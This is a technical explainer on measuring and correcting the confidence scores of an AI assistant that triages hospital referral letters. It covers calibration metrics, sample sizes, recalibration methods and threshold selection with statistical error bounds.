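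The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average size of the gaps, weighted by each band's share of the letters. Here it is 0.075, which equals the difference between mean confidence (82.7%) and accuracy (75.2%). The two are equal whenever every gap has the same sign, however the tester divides the scores. Nandakishore saw this with Laya, whose ECE was 0.214 under every binning scheme tried. But Laya was underconfident, and ECE doesn't show the direction of the error. A report should therefore also give mean confidence minus accuracy, which is +0.075 for the assistant and was −0.214 for Laya.

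A right mark at 0.95 adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the Brier total, and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. The top band has 360 right marks and 40 wrong ones, so it adds 360 × 0.0025 + 40 × 0.9025 = 37.0. The five bands add up to 172.1, and dividing by the 1,000 letters gives a Brier score of 0.172.

AUROC comes from the 752 × 248 = 186,496 pairs of a right mark and a wrong one. The right mark has the higher confidence in 114,664 of them, and the two tie in 36,148. Counting ties as half gives

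(114,664 + 18,074) / 186,496 = 0.71.

That is better than chance but leaves the wrong marks widely scattered. Forty of the 248 have a confidence of 0.95.

### Splitting the Brier score

A decomposition that the meteorologist Allan Murphy published in 1973 separates the effects of calibration and discrimination on the Brier score. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. In a band with confidence p and share right q, the average squared error is

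q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the squared calibration gap. The second is the error that would remain if the confidence were exactly q. Let w be each band's share of the letters and ȳ the overall accuracy. Averaging over the bands and rearranging the second term gives

Brier = Σw(p − q)² − Σw(q − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ).

For the 1,000 letters, this is 0.006 − 0.021 + 0.186, which comes to 0.172 before rounding. (The split is exact only when every score in a band is the same, as here.)

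The 0.006 is called reliability, although lower is better. An engineer could remove it by replacing each confidence with the assistant's accuracy in that band. The 0.021 is resolution, which measures how far the bands' accuracies spread around the average. Higher resolution lowers the Brier score, but it requires a more informative signal, such as a probe or a check on the retrieved guideline. Rescaling the confidences can't increase it. The 0.186 is base-rate uncertainty, the Brier score for stating 75.2% on every letter. It depends only on how often the assistant is right, so Brier scores from an easy test set and a hard one aren't comparable.

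The confidence scores improve on a constant score by only about 8%, and perfect recalibration would raise that to 11%. Most of the room for improvement is in the ranking. But even when the reliability term is small, errors near the cut-off can raise costs. The gate accepts the 250 letters scored 0.85 because the cut-off is 0.84. Sixty of those marks are wrong, which costs 60 × 25 = 1,500 units, whereas reviewing all 250 would have cost 1,000.

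*Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (Alves and Vermeersch, 2026) compares confidence scores for 10,705 answers from one small model, Gemma 2 2B, mostly to questions whose answers appear in a given passage. The results show that the headline figures can badly mislead a buyer. The last column shows how many answers a gate could accept while keeping 95% of the accepted ones right.

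| Source of confidence | ECE | Reliability | Resolution | Brier | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on activations | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.064 | 0.16 | 62.1% |
| Token probability | 0.11 | 0.029 | 0.051 | 0.134 | 15.4% |
| Laya option scorer | 0.07 | 0.005 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.2% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.006 | 0.012 | 0.15 | 0.0% |

Choosing a method by ECE or Brier score would have ruled out the probe, even though it was the only one of the four that could pass most of the answers through a gate at that accuracy. A simple rescaling cut the probe's ECE to 0.006 and its Brier score to 0.09, but the Brier score for stated confidence stayed at 0.15 because stated confidence had so little resolution. The ranking of methods may not hold for larger models, whose stated confidence is much better than this model's.

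AUROC was a better guide here, at 0.88 for the probe and 0.80 for token probability, but it understated the difference at the gate because it covers every possible cut-off and a gate uses only one. Meeting a strict accuracy target depends almost entirely on how many errors are among the highest scores. Mixing easy and hard cases can also inflate AUROC. If the assistant is right on 90% of 500 letters about adults and 70% of 500 letters about children, a score based only on the patient's group has an AUROC of 0.66, even though it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group.

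### Errors that ECE hides and errors that it invents

Suppose the assistant gives all 1,000 of those letters a confidence of 0.8. It gets 450 of the 500 adults' letters right and 350 of the 500 children's, so its overall accuracy is 80% and its ECE is 0. But the ECE for each group is 0.1, because the assistant is underconfident about adults and overconfident about children, and these errors cancel when the groups are combined. With the cut-off at 0.84, clinicians would review every adult's letter needlessly. With the lower cut-off of 0.79, which allowed for reviewers' own mistakes, the gate would accept every mark for a child, including 150 wrong ones.

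Real evaluations contain such cancellations. *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents* (2026) found overall gaps of 0.017 and 0.042 in a system that predicts whether an agent will succeed, but gaps between 0.11 and 0.14 in three subgroups. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) reports another test, in which Laya had an overall ECE of 0.073 but was overconfident by 0.22 on questions with more than ten options.

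Calculating calibration separately for each specialty, age group and type of letter reveals errors only in groups somebody thought to check. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) describes an automatic way to look for the others. The method trains a network to place cases with similar calibration errors close together, then averages the errors among neighbours. In a simulation of 10,000 cases with three hidden groups, the estimated errors had a correlation of 0.95 with the true ones, although the overall reliability diagram looked nearly perfect. Most hospitals will never label that many cases, so for a referral assistant the method is perhaps best for suggesting groups to check on new letters.

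The choice of bins matters for a similar reason. When confidence varies continuously, the tester has to group nearby scores into bins, and errors can cancel within a bin. If 100 letters at 0.81 are right 84% of the time and 100 at 0.89 are right 86% of the time, a single bin from 0.8 to 0.9 has an ECE of 0, while two narrower bins give 0.03. When scores are clumped, moving a boundary slightly can also shift a whole clump into another bin. For GPT-5.2 on a general-knowledge benchmark, *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that changing from 10 bins to 20 shifted ECE by up to about 13% of its value. If the assistant gives only a handful of values, each should have its own bin.

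Adding bins can make ECE less accurate, because ECE counts random noise as error. Calibrated scores in a bin will almost never be right at exactly the stated rate, and since ECE ignores the sign of each gap, these chance differences add up instead of cancelling. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, simulated a perfectly calibrated image classifier and found that ECE computed with 200 cases and 15 bins was regularly large. The bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, so a small test can understate how much a correction helped.

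An engineer can simulate the ECE that a perfectly calibrated assistant would get by chance. They keep the 1,000 confidences but replace the real results with simulated ones, counting each letter as right with a probability equal to its confidence. They then calculate ECE and repeat the process several thousand times. For the five bands above, the average is about 0.020 and values above 0.035 are rare, so the measured 0.075 is real miscalibration. With only 200 letters spread in the same way, the average would be about 0.045, and for a subgroup of 50 it would be roughly 0.09. Someone who splits a test set into twenty small groups will therefore find some with an alarmingly high ECE even if the assistant is perfectly calibrated, which is a good reason to name the important groups before looking at the results.

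Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins with equal numbers of cases over bins of equal width. They also propose adding bins until noise stops accuracy from rising from each bin to the next. They tested both versions of ECE on ten image classifiers, using a more careful estimate to judge which of three correction methods was best for each. Selecting a method by the usual ECE gave the best one for only three classifiers, compared with seven for their version. As a rough guide, Hanada and Futami's error bounds imply that the number of bins should grow with the cube root of the number of cases. If ten bins suit 1,000 letters, about six would suit 200.

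### How many letters are enough

To estimate an accuracy near 90% to within 3 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a test needs

n = 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.03² ≈ 384 cases.

Halving the margin requires four times as many letters. If the hospital wants the original margin for the marks that the gate accepts, it needs 384 accepted letters. The gate accepts 650 of the 1,000 letters above, so the test set needs about 590 letters.

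Testing calibration can take more cases than measuring AUROC. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) simulated 100 tests of a perfectly calibrated model for covid patients, each with 100 patients. Among patients with a predicted risk of 0.9, the measured risk ranged from about 0.6 to 1 across the tests. A common rule of thumb is to use at least 200 cases with the outcome and 200 without it to draw a calibration curve. Riley and colleagues consider such rules only a starting point, because the number needed also depends on how the predictions are spread. In an example from *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, which uses the same covid model, 347 patients were enough to estimate AUROC, but 949 were needed to estimate the calibration slope, which measures whether predictions are too extreme.

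These studies concern conventional statistical models, but the arithmetic applies to any probability. For the assistant, the two outcomes are right and wrong marks. More accurate systems need larger tests because they make fewer errors. The 1,000 letters include 248 wrong marks, which is enough to meet the rule of thumb. If the assistant were right 95% of the time, the hospital would need 4,000 letters to collect 200 errors.

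Rare, serious errors are the hardest to rule out. If the assistant marks 300 urgent letters and calls none of them routine, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate of such errors is below about 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would get through 300 letters without a mistake only 0.99³⁰⁰ = 4.9% of the time. The upper limit after n cases without an error is about 3/n. A single error in the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6%. With one urgent letter in twenty, a random sample would need 6,000 letters to include 300 urgent ones, so the hospital will have to select urgent letters deliberately. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* gives the same rule for drug trials and also raises the question of how thoroughly anyone looked when the count is zero.

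All these calculations assume that cases are independent. Ten letters from one doctor who habitually leaves out dates give the hospital less information than ten letters from ten doctors. The standard remedy is to repeatedly draw whole groups of related cases at random, with replacement, recalculate the measure each time and see how much it varies. Nandakishore did this for cases with five questions each, and one interval was 19% wider than when every question was treated as independent.

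### Changing the letters on purpose

Confidence scores that are accurate on ordinary letters may still be wrong when the wording changes, information is missing or a new kind of letter arrives, so each of these cases needs its own test.

To test whether wording affects the confidence scores, the hospital can have someone rewrite each of 200 letters in three ways without changing the medical facts, then compare the results. In their comparison of ten confidence methods, Xia and colleagues measured robustness as 1 minus the average standard deviation of the scores. This measure can be high even when rewording changes the gate's decisions. Confidences of 0.82, 0.86 and 0.90 for the same letter give a robustness of about 0.97, yet the gate would reject the first and accept the other two. The hospital should therefore count how many accept-or-review decisions change.

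A score that never changes would pass that test, so a second test should change the facts while barely changing the wording, for example from "no blood in the stool" to "blood in the stool". Xia and colleagues found that almost all the methods they tested, including stated confidence, were robust to new wording but responded very little when the meaning of the answer changed. On science questions, the most sensitive of the ten methods was a probe that reads the finished answer, but it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for sensitivity and was the least robust to reworded prompts.

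To test how the assistant handles missing information, a tester can delete the dates from a letter about weight loss or withhold the blood results. Clinicians then have to confirm that the letter can no longer be marked safely. If they do, the assistant should name what is missing or lower its confidence enough for the gate to stop the letter. As a control, the tester can delete an irrelevant sentence from other letters to check that the assistant is responding to the missing information rather than to any deletion.

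To test performance on unfamiliar letters, the hospital needs to hold back a whole category. For example, it could fit everything without letters from the skin clinic, then test on those letters alone. Alves and Vermeersch did the equivalent with six sets of questions that they had not used to fit their probe. Its AUROC fell modestly, from 0.88 to 0.83, but at an unchanged threshold the accuracy of accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. Even with a new threshold chosen using the new answers, the gate could accept only 21% of them at 95% accuracy, down from 62%. The language model was also less accurate on the new questions, which accounts for some of the drop. A threshold that works for one clinic therefore needs a new test before another clinic uses it.

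### The report

The hospital should write down its limits before anyone opens the final test set. For the 1,000 letters and a cut-off of 0.84, the main part of the report might look like this. The last two limits are invented for this example.

| Requirement | Limit | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted marks that are wrong | At most 5% | 15.4% (100 of 650), interval 13–18% | Fail |
| Letters sent to review | At most 30% | 35% (350 of 1,000) | Fail |
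| Calibration gap just above the cut-off | At most 5 points | 9 points too high at 0.85 | Fail |
| Urgent letters marked "routine" | At most 1% | Only about 50 urgent letters tested | Fail: too few cases |

The last line counts as a failure because 50 urgent letters are too few to demonstrate the limit. Even with no errors in those letters, the true error rate might still be nearly 6%. The tests with altered letters, the unanswerable letters and each named group need their own lines. Averaging the lines would defeat the purpose of separating them, since a good result on wording doesn't make up for missed urgent patients.

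No other cut-off would make this assistant acceptable. Accepting only the letters with a confidence score of 0.95 would still leave 10% of accepted marks wrong and send 60% of letters to review.

Rules fixed in advance sometimes produce unwelcome results. Nandakishore chose a threshold for Laya that kept errors among accepted answers to 9.2% on the fitting cases, just inside a 10% target, and froze it. The threshold missed the target on the final test cases. The frozen rule for choosing a correction method had also picked one that fitted the first set of cases too closely. Nandakishore reported both failures instead of switching to a method that would have looked better. A hospital needs its supplier to do the same.

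Once the hospital has seen the results for its 1,000 letters, it will need new letters to test the repaired assistant. It can still use the original letters for fitting, and the 250 with a confidence score of 0.85 are an obvious place to start.

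## Correcting the confidence scores

If marks scored 0.95 are right only 90% of the time, the hospital can correct the scores without retraining the model. Recalibration uses cases with known answers to measure how often marks with each score were right, then adjusts new scores to match. It needs only the scores and the outcomes, so it works with commercial models as well as open ones. The hospital can fit the correction on its 1,000 marked letters.

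### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling works on log-odds. A confidence of c has log-odds of z = ln(c/(1 − c)), which is zero when c is 0.5 and grows without limit as c approaches 1. The method divides z by a single number T, the temperature, and converts the result back to a confidence:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−z/T)).

A temperature above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, and one below 1 moves scores away from it. A confidence of 0.95 means odds of 19 to 1 and log-odds of 2.94. Dividing the log-odds by a temperature of 1.34 gives 2.20, which means odds of 9 to 1 and a confidence of 0.90. The same division changes the assistant's five scores as follows.

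| Original score | Letters | Share right | Corrected score | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 90% | 0.900 | 0.000 |
| 0.85 | 250 | 76% | 0.785 | 0.025 |
| 0.75 | 150 | 64% | 0.694 | 0.054 |
| 0.65 | 120 | 55% | 0.613 | 0.063 |
| 0.55 | 80 | 50% | 0.537 | 0.037 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.075 to 0.025, not far above the 0.020 or so expected from chance alone. With the cut-off still at 0.84, the 250 letters that used to score 0.85 now go to review, which saves a net 500 units. The gate now accepts only the top band, but it still fails both the error limit and the review limit.

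A temperature of 1.34 calibrates the top band exactly, which suits a gate that accepts only that band. Engineers more often choose the temperature with the lowest log loss, which is the average over all answers of −ln(c) for each right answer and −ln(1 − c) for each wrong one. For these letters, that temperature would be about 1.43 and would give almost the same ECE.

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, popularized temperature scaling after finding that it beat more flexible corrections on image classifiers. In one case it cut expected calibration error from 16.5% to 1.3%. Mattei and Loureiro (2026), in *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, trace the idea back to a 1958 calibration test by the statistician David Cox.

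Mattei and Loureiro also describe how the correction can fail when it is fitted on a small set of cases. If the set contains no errors, lowering the temperature always improves the log loss, so the best fit makes the model completely certain of everything. This could easily happen to a hospital that fitted the correction on 30 easy letters. They suggest not letting the correction raise confidence at all, or smoothing the fit slightly.

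Scores of exactly 100% cause a different problem because their log-odds are infinite. The engineer has to cap them before applying the temperature, and the choice of cap affects the corrected score. At a temperature of 1.34, a score capped at 0.99 becomes 0.97, while one capped at 0.9999 becomes 0.999.

### Platt scaling

Temperature scaling can't move a score from one side of 0.5 to the other. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, shows that if every score is above 0.5 but the model is right less than half the time, no temperature can bring ECE below 0.5 minus the accuracy. Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, got 22.4% of TruthfulQA questions right, so temperature scaling couldn't bring its ECE below 0.276. The best temperature gave an ECE of 0.283.

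Platt scaling, which John Platt published in 1999 for an older type of classifier, adds a second number that shifts all the log-odds up or down:

corrected confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−(az + b))).

This reduced the same model's ECE to 0.060. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) reports a similar result for Llama-3.2-3B's stated confidence on a set of factual questions. Temperature scaling reduced ECE from 0.568 to 0.302, while Platt scaling reduced it to 0.008. The 0.5 barrier applies when software corrects a single score. If the model gives a probability for each of several options, the engineer can raise each probability to the power 1/T and divide each result by their sum. A high temperature then moves the scores towards an equal split.

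For the 1,000 letters, the best fit is roughly a = 0.83 and b = −0.28, which gives an ECE of 0.007. Nearly all the improvement over temperature scaling is in bands that the gate already rejects, so the hospital would gain little from it. The method can become unstable when almost all the scores are close to 1. In one such group, an ordinary fitting routine produced a = 79,820.

### Histogram binning and isotonic regression

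The other two common methods don't assume a particular curve. Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces each new score with the share of right answers in its bin. With ten letters in a bin, one extra error lowers the corrected score by ten points, and two nearly equal scores on either side of a boundary can receive very different corrected scores.

Isotonic regression sets the bins from the data and never gives a higher original score a lower corrected score. The software sorts the cases by score and looks for neighbouring groups where the higher score has the lower accuracy. Suppose 17 of the 20 letters scored 0.80 were marked correctly, but only 15 of the 20 scored 0.82 were. The software merges the two groups and gives all 40 letters a score of 32/40, or 0.80. It keeps merging until accuracy rises from each group to the next.

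Merging scores discards information. In Shen's tests, isotonic regression reduced an average of 20 distinct scores to about five, and in the worst cases to one. When every mark has the same score, the gate can't separate the more reliable marks from the less reliable ones. A small group in which every mark is right also gets a score of exactly 1, which a gate will treat as certainty.

*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026) compared dozens of methods in nearly 2,000 experiments and found that smooth corrections beat binning. Binning methods often scored well on ECE but made the Brier score worse. The experiments used tabular and image data and did not include language models. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) tested language models that revise program code. It found little difference between Platt scaling, histogram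 binning and isotonic regression when there were plenty of cases, but found temperature scaling generally ineffective.

Binning does have the advantage that its remaining calibration error can be measured, while smooth methods tend to be less well calibrated than they appear, as Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) point out in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*. They propose fitting a smooth curve first and then binning its output.

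### Order, and why the test needs new letters

Temperature scaling can't change which of two letters has the higher score, because dividing both log-odds by the same positive number keeps them in the same order. The AUROC depends only on that order, so it stays at 0.71. Platt scaling preserves the order too, as long as a is positive. Shen proves more generally that any correction that preserves the order leaves the available combinations of coverage and error rate unchanged. The gate can still select the same groups of letters, but at different cut-offs.

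With three or more options, a temperature can slightly change how cases rank by their top score. Suppose one case has probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another has 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21. A temperature of 0.5 raises the top scores to 0.69 and 0.79, so the second case now ranks above the first. The effect is usually small. In Nandakishore's study of Laya, the open-weight option scorer, AUROC rose only from 0.766 to 0.780.

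Any correction looks better on the cases used to fit it than on new ones. Histogram binning, with one bin for each of the five scores, would bring the ECE on the 1,000 letters to exactly zero even if the scores were random, so that zero is no evidence of how well the correction will work on new letters. The ECE of 0.025 from temperature scaling is less suspect because the method fits only one number, but it still needs to be confirmed on new letters.

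In Nandakishore's study, isotonic regression fitted the data too closely. It had the lowest log loss of six methods on the fitting cases, at 0.446, but on new cases its log loss was 0.774, worse than the 0.703 for the uncorrected scores. Using a single temperature gave a log loss of 0.536 and cut ECE from 0.204 to 0.037. Nandakishore had also chosen the gate's threshold on the same cases used to fit the correction, and a later analysis attributed most of the gap between the error rate and its target to this. Fitting the correction had pushed the scores for errors in those cases below the threshold, but it couldn't do the same for errors in new cases. A hospital should fit the correction on one part of its fitting letters and choose the threshold on another.

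### When groups need opposite corrections

One temperature worked for Nandakishore because Laya was underconfident throughout that test. In a November 2026 tutorial, *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, Khan and Misri of Intel tested another version of Laya on 1,065 questions about support tickets, hardware faults, sentiment and urgency. They sorted the questions into four groups by type and number of options.

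| Group | Questions | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Temperature needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of 3 to 5 options | 681 | 68.7% | 0.633 | 0.75 |
| Choice of 12 options | 270 | 72.2% | 0.947 | 4.20 |
| Rating on a scale | 89 | 58.4% | 0.667 | 1.03 |
| Yes or no | 25 | 96.0% | 0.843 | 0.47 |

The pooled ECE was 0.073, but the average of the four groups' ECEs was 0.143. The best single temperature, 2.43, lowered the largest group's scores, which were already too low, and raised the pooled ECE to 0.173 and the group average to 0.210. Using a separate temperature for each group cut the pooled ECE to 0.039 and the group average to 0.073.

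Khan and Misri got these last figures by cross-fitting. They divided the cases into five parts, fitted the correction on four and applied it to the fifth, and repeated this until they had applied it to every part. They also limited the number of fitting cases to see how many labels each method needs. The table gives the number of fitting cases per group that brought the average ECE below 65% of its original value.

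| Method | Numbers to fit | Labelled cases per group | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | One | 10 | Can't move a single score across 0.5 |
| Platt scaling | Two | 20 | Unstable if nearly all scores are close to 1 |
| Histogram binning | One per bin | 40 | Jumps at bin boundaries |
| Isotonic regression | One per step | 80 | Overfits, and can return exactly 0 or 1 |

Platt scaling did better than temperature scaling once each group had at least 40 cases, and it did best of all with 320, at 0.046 against 0.078. These case counts are only a rough guide for other data. Two of the four groups had ECEs small enough to be due to chance, and the tutorial sensibly advises leaving the scores in such groups uncorrected.

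Khan and Misri aimed for a 10% error rate among the answers accepted by the gate. With the original scores and one cut-off, the gate accepted only 6.9% of questions, and 13.0% of those answers were wrong. The cut-off had to be extremely high to exclude confident errors on the 12-option questions, and it also excluded almost all other answers. After the correction, coverage rose to 46.3% with 10.5% errors. Keeping the original scores but giving each group its own cut-off worked nearly as well, with 45.4% coverage and 10.3% errors, so most of the gain came from treating the groups separately. Separate temperatures can change how cases from different groups rank against each other, while a single temperature barely changes the ranking. Neither approach reliably met the 10% target.

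In a harder test, the temperatures were fitted on six of the seven data sets and applied to the seventh. The average ECE fell only from 0.143 to 0.099, and ECE rose on two of the sets, including the urgency ratings, which are the closest thing in the tutorial to a hospital referral. Khan and Misri repeated both tests on 33 versions of Laya. The correction helped 31 of them when the data were split at random, but only 21 when a whole data set was held out.

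Even the harder test may be too easy. One language model wrote and labelled all the questions, so "accuracy" means agreement with that model, and all seven sets reflect its patterns of writing and labelling. A second model agreed with 94–99% of the labels, and dropping the disputed ones hardly changed the results, but both models could have made the same mistakes. No real customers or clinicians were involved. The tutorial is good evidence that opposite errors can cancel out in pooled figures, but weak evidence of how much a hospital would gain.

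Laya's settings file held a temperature of 0.1006 for the 12-option group, but the software replaced any value below 0.5 with 0.5. Engineers can catch this kind of error when installing a correction by comparing the running system's scores with the ones they calculated.

For the referral assistant, the natural groups are specialties and age groups. A specialty with 100 marked letters has enough to fit its own temperature or Platt correction. One with eight letters doesn't, and clinicians should probably review all of its letters until it has more. The hospital will need to refit these corrections if it changes models. Shen found that fitting one temperature per task, shared between models, gave an average ECE of 0.155, hardly better than the 0.157 from a single temperature for all models and tasks. Fitting one for each model on each task gave 0.072.

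### When recalibration is the wrong remedy

Recalibration can make confidence scores match observed accuracy, but the scores still aren't useful if they barely separate right answers from wrong ones. On school science questions, Platt scaling cut the ECE of Qwen2.5-0.5B from 0.497 to 0.022, yet its AUROC was 0.522, where 0.5 is chance. After the correction, a user could learn little more from the score on any question than that the model was right a third of the time. The referral assistant has a milder version of this problem, because every method described here would give the 40 wrong marks in the top band the same corrected score as the 360 right ones.

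A correction also depends on the mix of cases used to fit it. In the earlier example, where every letter scored 0.80 and the assistant was right for 90% of adults and 70% of children, half the letters were about children. If a new children's clinic raises their share to 80%, accuracy falls to 74% and the score is six points too high, even though the assistant hasn't changed. Separate corrections for adults and children would stay accurate. If the letters themselves change, the hospital needs new labels. When Khan and Misri put some of their test questions into capitals, a correction fitted on the ordinary text removed only 63% as much error as a new one would have.

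Bad labels are harder to notice. With the 10% labelling errors of the earlier example, recalibration will lower the score of marks that are actually right 92% of the time to 0.836. That is just below the cut-off, so the gate will send all of them to review unnecessarily. A test with the same labellers won't reveal the mistake, because the wrong scores will match the wrong labels almost perfectly.

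## Setting thresholds and bounding the error rate

Even with corrected scores, the hospital has to choose the threshold above which the gate accepts a mark. Raising the threshold lowers coverage (the share of letters accepted without review) and usually lowers selective risk (the error rate among those letters). The hospital also has to decide how far to trust an error rate measured on a limited number of letters.

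### The risk–coverage curve

A risk–coverage curve shows the selective risk at each level of coverage. For the 1,000 referrals, the gate can accept the highest-scored band alone or add the other bands one at a time. The costs below use the earlier figures of 25 units for an error that someone acts on and 4 for a review.

| Original scores accepted | Coverage | Wrong marks accepted | Selective risk | Total cost |
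|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0 | – | 4,000 |
| 0.95 | 40% | 40 | 10.0% | 3,400 |
| 0.85 and above | 65% | 100 | 15.4% | 3,900 |
| 0.75 and above | 80% | 154 | 19.3% | 4,650 |
| 0.65 and above | 92% | 208 | 22.6% | 5,520 |
| All | 100% | 248 | 24.8% | 6,200 |

When risk is plotted against coverage, the curve rises from 10% to 24.8%. Scores unrelated to correctness would give a flat line at 24.8%. The curve has five points because the assistant gives only five different scores. To reach a coverage between two points, the gate would have to pick at random among letters with the same score. For example, accepting half the letters at 0.85 would give 52.5% coverage and a risk of 13.3%.

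With the cut-off at 0.84 and uncorrected scores, the gate accepts the top two bands and the total cost is 3,900 units, only 100 less than the 4,000 for having clinicians review every letter. With corrected scores, the same cut-off accepts only the top band and the cost falls to 3,400, the lowest in the table. Accepting every mark would cost 6,200. If reviewers are wrong 5% of the time, reviewing everything costs 5,250 and accepting only the top band costs 4,150, so accepting only the top band is still the best choice.

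Comparisons between systems that abstain also need the curve, because a system can lower its error rate just by answering fewer questions. In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare two hypothetical models. The first attempts only 5% of the questions and gets 99% of those right, while the second attempts 80% and gets 90% right. The first gives fewer wrong answers and the second gives far more right ones, but neither count shows which model is better at choosing which questions to skip. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about, so a fair comparison has to measure both models at the same coverage.

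Zhang and colleagues compared an external threshold with TruthRL, a training method that teaches the model itself to abstain, using three open models and three sets of factual questions. Of the questions that the TruthRL models declined, the original models had got 84.3% wrong. For a semantic-entropy threshold applied to the original models, the figure was 84.6%. TruthRL still had a lower error rate, but only because its training had also improved the answers. Retraining it with different rewards for abstaining barely changed its coverage, whereas a hospital can change a threshold in a minute.

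Prompts also give little control over coverage. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) told three models to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70% of the questions, GPT-5 mini 29% and Llama 3 8B 0.2%. A longer prompt that stated the points for each outcome and added principles such as truthfulness worked much better. At matched coverage, it beat a threshold on stated confidence for Gemini and Llama, but not for GPT-5 mini, which got 35.5% of its answers wrong with the prompt and 32.3% with the threshold. A hospital could combine such a prompt with a threshold, but the number of letters reaching its reviewers shouldn't depend on a model's response to an instruction.

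### An upper bound on the error rate

The 400 letters in the top band are only a sample, so the true error rate could be higher than the observed 10% (40 errors). The Clopper–Pearson method gives an upper bound of 12.8%, because if the true rate were that high, a sample of 400 letters would contain 40 or fewer errors only 5% of the time. The hospital can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the true rate is at most about 13%. Here, 95% confidence means that the method sets the bound too low for at most one sample in twenty.

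Hoeffding's simpler formula adds √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) to the measured rate, where n is the number of accepted letters and δ is the risk the hospital will accept that the true rate exceeds the bound. With n = 400 and δ = 0.05, this adds 6.1 points and gives a bound of 16%. The exact method takes one line of code, so there is little reason to use the looser one.

Under these bounds, 400 accepted letters support the hospital's 5% limit only if at most 12 of the marks are wrong, a measured rate of 3%. With fewer than 59 accepted letters, even zero errors would not be enough.

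### The cost of trying several thresholds

The 95% confidence level applies to one threshold chosen in advance. If the hospital tries many thresholds and keeps whichever passes, it may keep one that passed by luck. With twenty independent tests of unsafe thresholds, each with a 5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is 64%. Tests on the same letters give correlated results, so the real chance is lower, but it is hard to say by how much.

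In July 2026, Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, proposed an abstention rule that allows for this:

1. Before looking at any outcomes, fix the target error rate α, the tolerated chance of failure δ and a list of K thresholds.
2. For each threshold, count the accepted answers in a set of marked cases and the errors among them.
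3. Calculate an upper bound on each error rate with confidence 1 − δ/K.
4. Choose the threshold with the highest coverage whose bound is no higher than α. If no threshold qualifies, report that the target is unattainable.

Dividing δ by K is called the Bonferroni correction. Each bound is too low with probability at most δ/K, so the probability that any of the K bounds is too low is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the rule either chooses a threshold that meets the target or chooses none.

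The referral assistant has five possible thresholds, so with δ at 0.05, each bound needs 99% confidence. This raises the bound for the top band from 12.8% to 14.0%. With a 15% target, the rule would accept only the top band, since the measured error rate for the top two is already 15.4%. With the hospital's actual limit of 5%, the rule would correctly report that the target is unattainable for this assistant.

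Testing the thresholds in a fixed order avoids dividing δ among them. The engineer decides the order in advance, tests each threshold with the full δ and stops at the first failure. The procedure can choose an unsafe threshold only if the first unsafe one in the order passes its test, and the probability of that is at most δ. *Learn then Test* (2021) is the general framework behind both approaches.

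Dong and Shinnou say they used fixed-order testing in their experiments, but their pseudocode continues testing after a failure and keeps the last threshold that passes. Their proof doesn't cover that procedure, so a hospital should build the version with the fixed list and the correction.

The experiments used seven older models, among them Llama 3.1 8B and two versions of Vicuna, with semantic entropy as the score. With a 10% target on multiple-choice questions, the average error rate on new cases was between 7.1% and 9.2%, depending on the model. With a 5% target, the procedure found no acceptable threshold for the larger Vicuna in 86 of 100 random splits of the data. In the other 14, the model's error rate averaged 5.5%, above the target.

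### When a guarantee rarely gives an answer

*Certified by Abstention* (Balaji, 2026) explains how a valid method can produce results like those 14. The guarantee counts an answer of "unattainable" as a success, so if a method with 90% confidence chooses a threshold for only 10 samples in 100, all ten choices could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. In one simulation with known error rates, the corrected rule chose a threshold in only 0.4% of samples, and 69% of those choices missed the target. Most misses in the simulations were small, with a median between 4% and 12% of the target, so with a 10% target the error rate would typically be 10.4% to 11.2%. Before trusting a chosen threshold, the hospital should redraw its marked letters at random many times and see how often the rule chooses any threshold.

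When no threshold passes, the usual reason is a small sample. With a 10% target error rate, 90% confidence and twenty thresholds, a threshold must accept at least 51 cases to pass, even if all of them are correct. With a single threshold, the minimum is 22. Balaji therefore starts the fixed-order tests at a threshold that accepts enough cases to have a realistic chance of passing. The strictest threshold accepts only a handful, so starting there would end the procedure at once. On school maths problems, with seven small open models and at most 158 marked problems for each, this change raised average coverage from 5% to 16%. The target error rate was three-quarters of each model's ordinary rate.

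More labeled cases help only if the confidence score ranks answers well. In another simulation, the model was wrong 16% of the time and the target error rate was 12%. About 500 labeled cases were enough to accept half the answers when the score's AUROC was 0.76, but 3,000 were too few when it was 0.66. The referral assistant's AUROC is 0.71, so the hospital would probably gain more from a better confidence score than from another thousand labeled cases.

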